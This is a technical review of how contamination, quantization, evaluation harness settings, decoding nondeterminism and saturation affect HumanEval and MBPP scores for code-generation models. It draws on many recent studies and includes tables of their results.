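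*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for leaked problems so far. The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, and looked for "semantic duplicates", items that are worded differently from a test problem but would still teach a model to solve it. Every MBPP problem had at least one. Seven standard filters, including those from the GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 reports, together removed 0.57% of the duplicates.

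A share of 100% also reflects how ordinary MBPP's problems are. One of the duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain several of those. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) excludes such basic tasks from its contamination counts for this reason. It also grades the overlap instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A training exercise can be the same task as the test problem, a close variant (such as finding the largest number in a list versus finding the largest number and its position), or a different task with the same underlying logic.

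Spiesberger and colleagues also measured what duplicates do to scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a set of MBPP problems and tested it on both halves, with HumanEval as a control:

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
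| Similar text, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies raised scores almost only on the copied problems, which is consistent with memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised all three scores, including HumanEval by almost 12 points. It's debatable whether that should count as contamination, because the model learned skills from one set of exercises that helped it solve another, though those skills may be limited to short Python exercises. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

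### Contamination in current models

Leak rates still differ enormously between families. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the share of test examples that had leaked in four recent base models (models before instruction training):

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
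| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash's rate of 96.3% is 158 of the 164 problems. The rates are much lower on HumanEval+, which uses the same 164 problems, so this measure depends on the exact form of the text. A low rate doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the problems. The rates also don't show how many points each model gained from leaked problems.

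Memorised code also turns up in larger tasks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which models rebuild whole software projects from a specification. Three Claude models each wrote programs that shared more than half of their 12-token sequences with the original project on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. Even that much overlap was far from a guarantee that the program worked.

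When the training data are secret, researchers can look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to prompts, on the theory that an answer breaks down abruptly if the model memorised it but not if the model understood the problem. On a scale where higher means more fragile, StarCoder reached 0.8 on one set of programming problems, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. The method can't prove a leak, though, because an answer can also be fragile when the model barely understands the problem, as Djiré and colleagues point out.

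### New problems and rare languages

Another approach is to use problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues, keeps adding new programming problems and records when each one came out. An evaluator can then test a model on problems released after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. If the model does much worse on those than on older problems, contamination is a likely cause.

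The comparison needs the right cutoff and plenty of new problems. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) splits 1,000 data-science tasks, based on Stack Overflow questions, at June 2024. Pass rates were on average 3.5% lower on the newer tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. Only 96 tasks were new, so each model's score on them has a standard error of about five points. Both models also came out in 2026, so their training data may well include questions from after June 2024. New problems can also be harder or easier than old ones, and they stop being new once the next generation of models trains on them.

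Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 problems and asked five models to solve each one in Python, JavaScript and five rarely used languages, which have between 340 and 60,000 times fewer public GitHub projects than Python. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than nine in the rare languages, even when it could run its program and correct the errors.

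This result is weak evidence about leaked problems because the rare languages are deliberately difficult. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Someone who had learned to solve all 80 problems in Python without relying on leaked answers would probably struggle with them too. The experiment shows that coding skill depends heavily on familiarity with the language, and HumanEval and MBPP test only Python, the language that models know best.

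### Why a compressed copy is a safer comparison

Let s be the share of problems that a model would solve without contamination, L the share that leaked into its training data, and g the gain in its pass rate on those problems. Then

observed pass rate = s + L·g.

For StarCoderBase on MBPP, L is 0.208 and g is about 0.37 (if the leaked problems are as hard as the rest), which gives the eight points estimated above. For two models from different families, the observed gap is

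(s₁ − s₂) + (L₁g₁ − L₂g₂).

The second bracket can be several points in either direction, and outsiders usually can't calculate it because they don't have the training data. A compressed copy has the same training history as its original, so L is the same for both and the gap becomes

(s₁ − s₂) + L(g₁ − g₂).

If compression doesn't change g, contamination cancels out.

That holds only if the copy has had no further training. Developers often retrain a model after pruning it, and distillation is a form of training, so either can introduce leaked problems that were not in the original model's training data.

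The effect of checkpoint selection doesn't cancel completely either. Developers may have chosen the original model partly because it scored well by luck on HumanEval's 164 problems. Compression changes some of the model's answers, so the compressed copy will tend to lose part of that luck, and its score can drop a little even if its general skill is intact.

### Do memorised answers survive quantization?

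The remaining assumption is that compression leaves g unchanged. Few experiments bear on this, and they don't agree.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports an early experiment on a tiny language model with 600,000 weights. Cutting each weight from 32 bits to 8 changed neither the model's accuracy nor its memorisation of secrets planted in the training text.

Sasi (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Bits and Memories*, using passages that three small Pythia models are known to have memorised. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Sasi measured general ability with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

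| Model size | Memorised passages kept at 8 bits | Kept at 4 bits (NF4) | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97% | 39% | 41% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 4% |

Sasi concludes that quantization removes memorised text faster than general ability. At eight bits there was almost no change to compare. At four bits the billion-parameter model lost 28% of its memorised passages while its perplexity barely changed, but matching passages exactly is a stricter test than perplexity. One wrong token spoils a 32-token match, so an extra 1% chance of error per token would be enough to lose about 28% of them (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). Sasi also used passages that the full-precision model was known to reproduce, so compression could remove many more matches than it could add.

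Sasi expects larger models to keep more of what they memorised, but this is also uncertain, because the share retained fell before it rose and a billion parameters is small by current standards.

In *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider can tell whether a model was trained on a given text, using signs such as how confidently the model predicts it. Eight-bit quantization made almost no difference. With four bits, the smallest Pythia model's score on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code, fell by 6.6%, while the outsider's detection score fell by only 1.6%. Despite the gap between these percentages, the model's coding skill and its memory of training text may have declined about equally, because pure guessing already earns a detection score of 50%. If the original score was about 65%, a 1.6% fall removes about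 one of the 15 points above chance, or about 7%, close to the loss in CodeBLEU.

None of these experiments measured pass rates, and there seems to be no published test of whether compression affects leaked and clean problems differently. The effect could matter. If a compressed model's pass rate falls by a on leaked problems and by b on clean ones, then

observed loss = L·a + (1 − L)·b.

Suppose that compression lowers the pass rate on clean problems by two points and that a fifth of the benchmark leaked. If the model keeps all its memorised answers, the observed loss is 1.6 points. If it loses some of them and the pass rate on leaked problems falls by ten points, the observed loss is 3.6 points. With a leak as large as ERNIE-5.5-Flash's on HumanEval, most of the score could come from memorised answers, and it would then be a very poor measure of how compression affected the model's ability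 to solve new problems.

Riddell and colleagues published their list of matches, so researchers could test whether quantization affects leaked problems differently from others. They could quantize StarCoderBase to four bits and compare how much its score drops on the 104 MBPP problems seen in the Stack with how much it drops on the other 396. Each of the 104 problems is worth about one percentage point of the score on that group, so the test would detect only a large difference.

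## Why does the same model get different scores in different reports?

A model's pass rate depends on how the evaluator asks for a program and on what the test harness does with the answer, so two teams can test the same model on the same 164 HumanEval problems and publish different scores. Researchers comparing two versions of StarCoderBase would therefore have to score both in exactly the same way.

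*dQwen3.5* (2026) introduces a family of diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of strictly from left to right. To check its harness, the team rescored four earlier models and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about two points, but Dream-7B's HumanEval score dropped from the published 57.9% to 44.5%, which means it solved 22 fewer problems. The team attributes the gap to different generation or post-processing choices in Dream's own scripts. LLaDA-8B fell only from 35.4% to 33.5%, so Dream's lead over it shrank from 22.5 points to 11.

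Scores on larger coding tasks also depend on the harness. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the mean solve rate of the same six model variants ranged from 2.1% to 9.3% across harnesses.

### Settings that change a score

For chat models, evaluators usually put an instruction before HumanEval's unfinished function. Without it, a model may explain the function or return only the missing lines, and the harness may fail to turn either answer into a working program.

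Chat models also need a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn of a conversation. If an evaluation uses a different template from the one used in training, or none, the model may ramble or never produce the marker that ends its answer.

Templates can also add text that the evaluator didn't write. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints the full prompts from its experiments. The Qwen2.5 prompt includes a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that introduces the model as a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. The Llama 3.1 prompt includes a knowledge cutoff and a date for "today". An evaluator who leaves the system prompt blank may therefore still be using one.

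In October 2024, Kurtić and three colleagues wrote for the software company Red Hat that sensitivity to the chat template's format was a likely source of complaints about quantized models. If only the quantized copy gets a faulty template, any drop in its score looks like damage from compression.

Such faults can be hard to trace afterwards. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, reran two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval and MBPP. In an earlier run, about 0.4% of their answers had been empty or invalid Python. In the new run, 63% and 67% were, mostly because of extra closing brackets, while the original model stayed at 0.4%. The earlier run's records didn't include the template, the stop settings or checksums of the model files, so Fetanat couldn't tell whether the cause was the template, damaged files or something else.

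Reports also differ in how many worked examples they put in the prompt before the real problem. These examples show the model how to format its answer and where to stop, and they probably help base models most. *dQwen3.5* uses no examples for HumanEval and three for MBPP. Their effect is hard to isolate from published scores because reports that use different numbers of examples usually differ in other settings too.

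The rule for extracting code from an answer can change the score, because chat models usually put code in a marked block, often with an explanation around it. For one of the damaged models, Fetanat found valid Python in 33.10% of answers when taking the last block, 33.12% when accepting any block, and 0.04% when treating the whole answer as code. The choice of block matters more when a model adds a second block with a usage example, because a harness that takes the last block then tests the example instead of the solution.

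Generation ends when the model writes one of a set of strings called stop sequences. If these are too loose, the model may finish a correct function and then write a loop that prints forever, so the program times out. Stop sequences that are too strict can cut off a helper function that the main function needs.

A token limit can also cut an answer short, especially for reasoning models, whose reasoning counts towards the same limit. Yuan and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for others. Truncation tends to leave recognisable signs, such as an unclosed bracket at the end. Fetanat found that pattern in only 1 of the 36,051 invalid answers from one model, and so ruled out the 1,024-token limit as their main cause.

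Temperature can change even pass@1. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its random samples, its expected score on that problem is 0.6 with sampling, but either 0 or 1 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding often turns a 60% chance into a pass and a 20% chance into a failure, so the overall score can rise or fall.

### Twenty-seven prompts for the same problems

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic measurement of prompt effects. The researchers gave five OpenAI models the HumanEval+ problems with every combination of three output formats (free-form, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior Python expert) and three levels of urgency. The middle level asked for thoroughness and accuracy, and the highest described a production outage and threatened the model with losing its job. Each model received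 27 prompts per problem, for a total of 22,140 answers across the five models.

| Model | Bare prompt | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

The gap between the best and worst of 27 prompts overstates the effect of wording, because chance alone would spread the scores by several points. But some effects are large. Adding only the request for thoroughness raised GPT-4o's score from 79.3% to 87.8%, a gain of 14 problems. Adding a persona to the system prompt made little difference. For the four GPT models, average scores with and without one differed by less than 1.7 points.

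The effects of separate prompt changes don't simply add up. For GPT-4o-mini, adding only a request for JSON raised the score from 73.8% to 79.3%. The separate effects of JSON, the expert persona and the request for thoroughness add up to a predicted score of 85.4% for all three together, but the actual score was 73.2%, one problem below the bare prompt. The GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. An evaluator therefore can't test each part of a prompt separately and assume that the combination is harmless.

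o3-mini ranked last of the five models on the bare prompt, but its best score was the highest in the study. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that an output format gives the model's hidden reasoning a useful structure. But o3-mini scored at least 77% with every other prompt, including those that added only a persona or a plea for urgency. The bare prompt was just the unfinished function, so a likelier explanation is that o3-mini often answered it in a form that the harness couldn't use. If so, most of the 32-point range doesn't reflect coding skill.

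The output format can also make code harder to extract. JSON strings represent a program's line breaks as escape codes, sometimes with an extra backslash. Jadhav and colleagues report that pass rates drop to nearly zero if the harness doesn't convert these codes back correctly.

### Which MBPP?

Even the set of MBPP problems varies between reports. For example, *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 175 problems to test a method that plans a solution only after a first attempt fails.

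| Version | Problems | Benchmark tests in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 974 | Depends on the harness |
| Original test set | 500 | All three in Austin and colleagues' evaluation |
| Hand-checked subset | 427 (426 in the original paper) | Depends on the harness |
| Hand-checked problems in the test set | 257 | None in Fetanat's main evaluation |
| Earlier MBPP+ | 399 | One in EvalPlus's standard prompt |
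| Later MBPP+ | 378 | One in EvalPlus's standard prompt |
| Yoon and colleagues' sample | 175 | None |

A model's MBPP score can shift by several points depending on which test problems a report uses. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 257 hand-checked test problems and 55% of the other 243, which have vaguer descriptions. It would score 70% on the hand-checked subset and 62.7% on the full test set.

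Hiding the tests can have a much larger effect, because the required function name often appears nowhere else. Fetanat let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct try each of the 257 MBPP problems 128 times. When the prompt left out the function name, the model solved 32 problems at least once. In a new run with the names supplied, it solved 204. On HumanEval, where the prompt always includes the name, it solved 154 of 164. Most of its failures in the first MBPP run were therefore probably due to wrong names.

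Tests in the prompt also show the types and order of the inputs and settle some ambiguities. They especially help systems that run their own code before answering, because these systems can check their answers against the tests that will score them. Yoon and colleagues left the tests out for this reason, but their prompt template includes the name of the function to write.

Two MBPP scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same problems and the prompts give away the same information.

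### Llama 3.1 8B: 72.6% or 67.3%?

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a HumanEval score of 72.6% for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. Kurtić and colleagues measured 67.3% for the same model without compression, a difference of 5.3 points, or about nine problems. Yoon and colleagues got 68.3% with worked examples and a temperature of 0.3.

Decoding may explain part of the gap. Meta's score corresponds to 119 of the 164 problems, which is consistent with generating one program per problem. Solving 110 problems would give 67.1% and solving 111 would give 67.7%, so the 67.3% that Kurtić and colleagues report must be an average over several programs per problem, presumably sampled at random. The prompts may also differ, and the scores alone don't show how much each setting contributed.

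The gap matters when someone evaluates a compressed model and takes the baseline from the developer's report. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit GPTQ version scored 67.1%, which is 0.2 points below the baseline they measured themselves. Compared with Meta's 72.6%, it would seem to have lost 5.5 points.

Similar scores can also be misleading. On MBPP, Kurtić and colleagues report 68.1% for the uncompressed model, and Yoon and colleagues report 66.9%. Yoon and colleagues used a sample of 175 problems, of which the model solved 117, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

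### A faulty setup in *Precision or Peril*

Measuring the baseline and the compressed model with one harness removes many of these differences, but only if the harness works. In *Precision or Peril*, Melin, Torek and colleagues (2026) tested four seven-billion-parameter models before and after AWQ quantization. They gave each model the benchmark's prompt unchanged, generated one program per problem at temperature 0.1, and ran the tests on the output without preprocessing it.

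| Model | HumanEval+: original | 8-bit | 4-bit | MBPP+: original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| StarCoder2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Instruct | 25.6% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| WizardCoder | 27.4% | 19.5% | 21.3% | 28.3% | 24.8% | 26.1% |

Two of these models scored far higher in Lozhkov and colleagues' evaluation, where CodeLlama-7B got 25.6% on HumanEval+ and 41.6% on the same version of MBPP+, and StarCoder2-7B got 29.9% on HumanEval+. The models' small size can't explain a gap between two evaluations of the same models, although Melin and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the low scores, along with the lack of prompt engineering.

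The outputs suggest a fault in the evaluation setup. Melin and colleagues found functions defined over and over, endless print statements, and README text in place of code. A base model often produces output like this when generation has no stopping rule. Many of the failed outputs may contain a correct function followed by text that crashes or never finishes. A stop sequence or an extraction step would have removed that text.

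Melin and colleagues conclude that quantization has mixed effects, with little change for CodeLlama and StarCoder2 and large changes for the other two. To see what a setup fault does to such a conclusion, let p be the share of a model's functions that are right and h the share of those that survive the harness. If we ignore false passes,

observed pass rate = p·h.

If quantization leaves h unchanged, the observed loss is the true loss multiplied by h. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, h is about 3.7/25.6 = 0.14, if we take Lozhkov and colleagues' score as p. A true loss of five points would then appear as 0.7 points, or about one problem. StarCoder2 solved only one HumanEval+ problem before quantization, so its score could fall by at most one problem. The small changes in these two models' scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether quantization harmed them.

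If h changes, the score can change even when p doesn't. A model with p = 0.40 drops from 26% to about 14% when h falls from 0.65 to 0.36. Mistral's HumanEval+ score fell by roughly this much after quantization. On MBPP+, however, its 8-bit and 4-bit versions each solved 136 problems, while the original solved 110. Rounding damage should usually be smaller at 8 bits than at 4, and it is unlikely to help a model solve 26 more problems. Quantization may have made Mistral stop cleanly less often on HumanEval+ and more often on MBPP+.

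A change like that is a real effect of quantization and would matter to anyone using the raw output. But it isn't a loss of coding skill, and a better harness would remove much of it. Evaluators can catch such faults by comparing the baseline with published scores and reading some of the failed programs. They can also report the share of outputs that are valid Python, as Fetanat recommends, though a valid program may still run forever.

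### Why greedy decoding isn't repeatable

Even with every setting fixed, two greedy runs can give different answers because the result also depends on how the hardware adds numbers. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't guarantee identical results, although Kurtić and colleagues chose it "for full reproducibility" when they compared the wording of different models' answers.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

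A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into groups, adds up each group and then combines the totals. The grouping can depend on the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the kernel (the low-level routine that does the calculation) and the batch size (the number of prompts that run together). Many servers use continuous batching, in which prompts constantly join and leave the batch. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* lists this as a reason repeated evaluations with the same model and settings can produce different outputs.

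The tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Every later token depends on that choice. In a program, one different token can start a loop instead of a one-line expression, and the two versions may treat an empty list differently.

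Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models on two sets of maths problems and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench. They ran greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They repeated this in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and in 32-bit FP32. The results for the 182 easy LiveCodeBench problems include:

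| Model | Standard deviation of score, BF16 | FP32 | Problems with differing answers, BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 points | 0.25 | 96% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0 | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.31 | 0.29 | 100% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 0.37 | 100% | 11% |

Llama's answers differed somewhere on 175 of the 182 problems, but its score changed by only about a point. Most changes in wording don't affect whether a program passes, and gains on some problems offset losses on others. The scores of the two distilled models, which write out long chains of reasoning, varied more. The largest variation was 9.15 points, for the distilled Qwen model on AIME 2024, a maths test with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

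If each team's score has a standard deviation of one point for this reason, the difference between two teams' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, or just over two HumanEval problems. Yuan and colleagues didn't test HumanEval, where answers are usually short and have less room to diverge.

Random sampling has the same weakness, but averaging over more runs can reduce it. On AIME 2024 in BF16, the distilled Qwen model's average score varied between configurations by 1.72 points with 16 runs and 0.37 with 64. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and error bars of several sampled runs, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

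FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations.

A later fix keeps the lower precision and makes the order of the sums independent of the batch size. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. With their "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generation was slower. The fix makes runs repeatable on one system, but a different type of GPU may still add the numbers in a different order.

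These fixes don't make a quantized model and its baseline do the same arithmetic. The two usually run on different kernels, so some answers would probably change even if rounding the weights did no harm, just as some change when an uncompressed model runs twice.

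## Can the two benchmarks still rank models from different families?

A setup difference that shifts scores by two or three points matters little when one model scores 40% and another 80%. It matters much more near the top of the scale. Most strong models now score so high on HumanEval that the benchmark no longer separates them, a problem known as saturation.

### From 28.8% to almost 100%

Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval in July 2021. GPT-4 scored 88.4% in Liu and colleagues' tests two years later, and by 2024 GPT-4o had reached 91.0%, according to Dai and colleagues. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models from different developers one attempt at each HumanEval problem. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only two of the 164, scoring 98.8%.

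MBPP scores rose even further. In 2021, about 15% of the samples from Austin and colleagues' largest model passed. In Sharifloo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 each solved 369 of 378 problems, or 97.6%.

Leaderboards for 2026 show the same crowding, but their order isn't credible. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists HumanEval scores of 97.3% for o4-mini, 96.3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and o3-mini, and 95.1% for GPT-5. That puts o4-mini, a small model, ahead of the newer and larger GPT-5. CodeSOTA defines its scores as results from a single greedy sample, but no model can score 97.3% that way, because 159 solved problems give 97.0% and 160 give 97.6%. At least some entries must come from other setups. LLM Stats, a similar site, ranks 65 models, with Kimi K2 0905 first at 94.5%. Developers reported nearly all of the scores on LLM Stats themselves.

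The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, seem to leave more room below a perfect score. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 94.1% on HumanEval+ and 79.7% on MBPP+ when the prompt included up to three examples.

Better coding skill may not be enough to gain all of the 20 points missing on MBPP+. When Liang and colleagues added the correct outputs to prompts that had only the example inputs, the MBPP+ scores of all five models rose by 3.5 to 7.5 points, probably partly because the outputs clarify details that the descriptions leave open.

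### Who still reports the scores

Most developers have stopped publishing HumanEval and MBPP scores for new models. For *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only four models had a HumanEval score and four had an MBPP score, while 56 had a LiveCodeBench version 6 score and 57 had a score on SWE-bench, in which models fix real issues in existing software projects.

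Two later releases, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026), fit the same pattern. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists their developers' results on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, benchmarks in which a model works through larger tasks as an agent.

HumanEval now appears mainly in reports on base models and on smaller or more specialised ones. DeepSeek reports zero-shot HumanEval scores of 69.5% to 76.8% for the base versions of its V4 models. *dQwen3.5* uses both benchmarks for its diffusion models. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) uses versions of both for Indian languages, and even there the HumanEval scores range from 79.8% to 99.7%.

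### How few problems separate strong models

A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight problems. Any ranking of models above that level depends on a handful of problems.

More generally, a problem that every model solves can't help to rank them, and neither can a problem that none of them solves. Sharifloo and colleagues' results show how many problems are left:

| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench v6 | BigCodeBench-Hard |
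|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 378 | 175 | 148 |
| Solved by all six models | 113 | 318 | 43 | 14 |
| Solved by none | 1 | 2 | 35 | 76 |
| Solved by some | 50 | 58 | 97 | 58 |

MBPP has more than twice as many problems as LiveCodeBench v6 but far fewer that some of these models solve and others fail. MBPP is too easy for these models, while BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks use external code libraries, is too hard. More than half of its problems were solved by none of the models.

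The two best models on HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, got different results on only seven problems, of which Claude solved six. On LiveCodeBench, which is about the same size, Claude solved 19 more problems than Qwen3-Coder.

Faulty tests also account for a growing share of the failures as models improve. Let p again be the share of a model's programs that are right, and e the share of its right programs that fail. If we ignore false passes, the share of all failures that are false fails is

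pe / (1 − p + pe).

If 2% of problems have faulty tests (e = 0.02), those tests cause about 4% of the failures of a model that solves 70% of problems correctly (p = 0.70). For a model with p = 0.97, which would score about 95%, they cause 39% of the failures, or about three of eight on HumanEval. A perfect programmer would score 98%. To score higher, a model would have to give the wrong answers that the faulty tests accept, which it might do if it had memorised them.

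Some of the remaining failures are real mistakes. Problem 132, the only HumanEval problem that all six models failed, is to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair. The models treated it as the more familiar task of checking whether brackets balance. But difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often on problems with longer and more intricate solutions, while Sharifloo and colleagues found no significant link of this kind on HumanEval or MBPP. (With so few failures on those two, they could have missed a weak one.)

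Zhu and colleagues measured how closely developers' reported scores cluster on each benchmark. With roughly the top and bottom tenth of scores excluded, the spread was 12 points on HumanEval and 6 on MBPP, compared with 26 on SWE-bench and 47 on LiveCodeBench v6. The HumanEval and MBPP figures are rough because each is based on four models.

Their overall index combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room is left for higher scores, and how many capable models have reported scores on it. HumanEval ranked 113th and MBPP 129th out of 158 benchmarks. HumanEval's rank is, if anything, too high, because one part of the index counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. For HumanEval that is about 0.3 points, or half a problem, so even a one-problem lead counts as a difference.

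### Difficulty and topics

Both benchmarks contain many easy problems and cover a narrow range of subjects. Dai and colleagues found that 77% of the problems in MBPP's test set are about mathematics or lists, and that their descriptions average only 16 words.

They also sorted HumanEval's problems by what makes them hard for a model, such as a long description with irrelevant details, an unusual rule or a solution with many steps. About 18% of the problems need only basic operations, and another 20% mostly need familiarity with Python. The three models they studied made few errors on either group, so more than a third of the benchmark did little to distinguish the models. Errors were most common on problems with several steps or constraints.

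Dai and colleagues' own benchmark, MHPP, has 210 problems, 30 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, with descriptions that average 168 words. GPT-4o's pass rate was 51.1%. The mix of problems affects the gaps between models as well as their scores. GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 by 33 points on multi-step problems, but by only 21 on problems that mainly test knowledge of Python. A benchmark with few multi-step problems therefore tends to understate the difference between two such models.

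The kinds of problem a benchmark includes can also change how models rank. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o Mini by 0.9 points overall on the MHPP benchmark, but GPT-4o Mini was ahead on three of the seven kinds of problem. Most of those three leads were small enough that chance could explain them.

### Do harder benchmarks give the same ranking?

The answer depends heavily on which harder benchmark we use. These are the pass rates from Sharifloo and colleagues' tests:

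| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench v6 | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 95.7% | 97.6% | 58.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5% | 97.6% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 27.7% |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 82.9% | 93.9% | 37.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 91.5% | 42.9% | 31.8% |

A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. HumanEval's rank correlation with LiveCodeBench is 0.94, because only Mistral and Llama change places among the six models. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings would agree at least this well, so the match is unlikely to be luck, even with so few models. MBPP's correlation with LiveCodeBench is weaker, at 0.75.

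HumanEval's correlation with BigCodeBench-Hard is about −0.2, and MBPP's is about 0. Llama-3.3-70B ranks last on both HumanEval and MBPP but first on BigCodeBench-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first on HumanEval but fifth on BigCodeBench-Hard.

This is weak evidence against HumanEval, because BigCodeBench-Hard barely separates these models either. Llama solved only eight more problems than Claude. Sharifloo and colleagues also found that Llama often beat Claude by taking the instructions literally. In one task, the tests expected every address in a network. Llama passed by including them all, but Claude failed because it skipped two special addresses, as Python programmers conventionally do.

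A similar reversal occurs among DeepSeek's base models:

| Base model | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 59.2% |

V3.2 is last on HumanEval by almost seven points and first on BigCodeBench by almost five. Saturation can't explain this, because the models, all from DeepSeek, score well below the maximum on both benchmarks. V3.2 may be worse than the other versions at writing short, self-contained functions but better at using libraries. DeepSeek also set up the two tests differently, with three worked examples in the BigCodeBench prompt and none in the HumanEval prompt.

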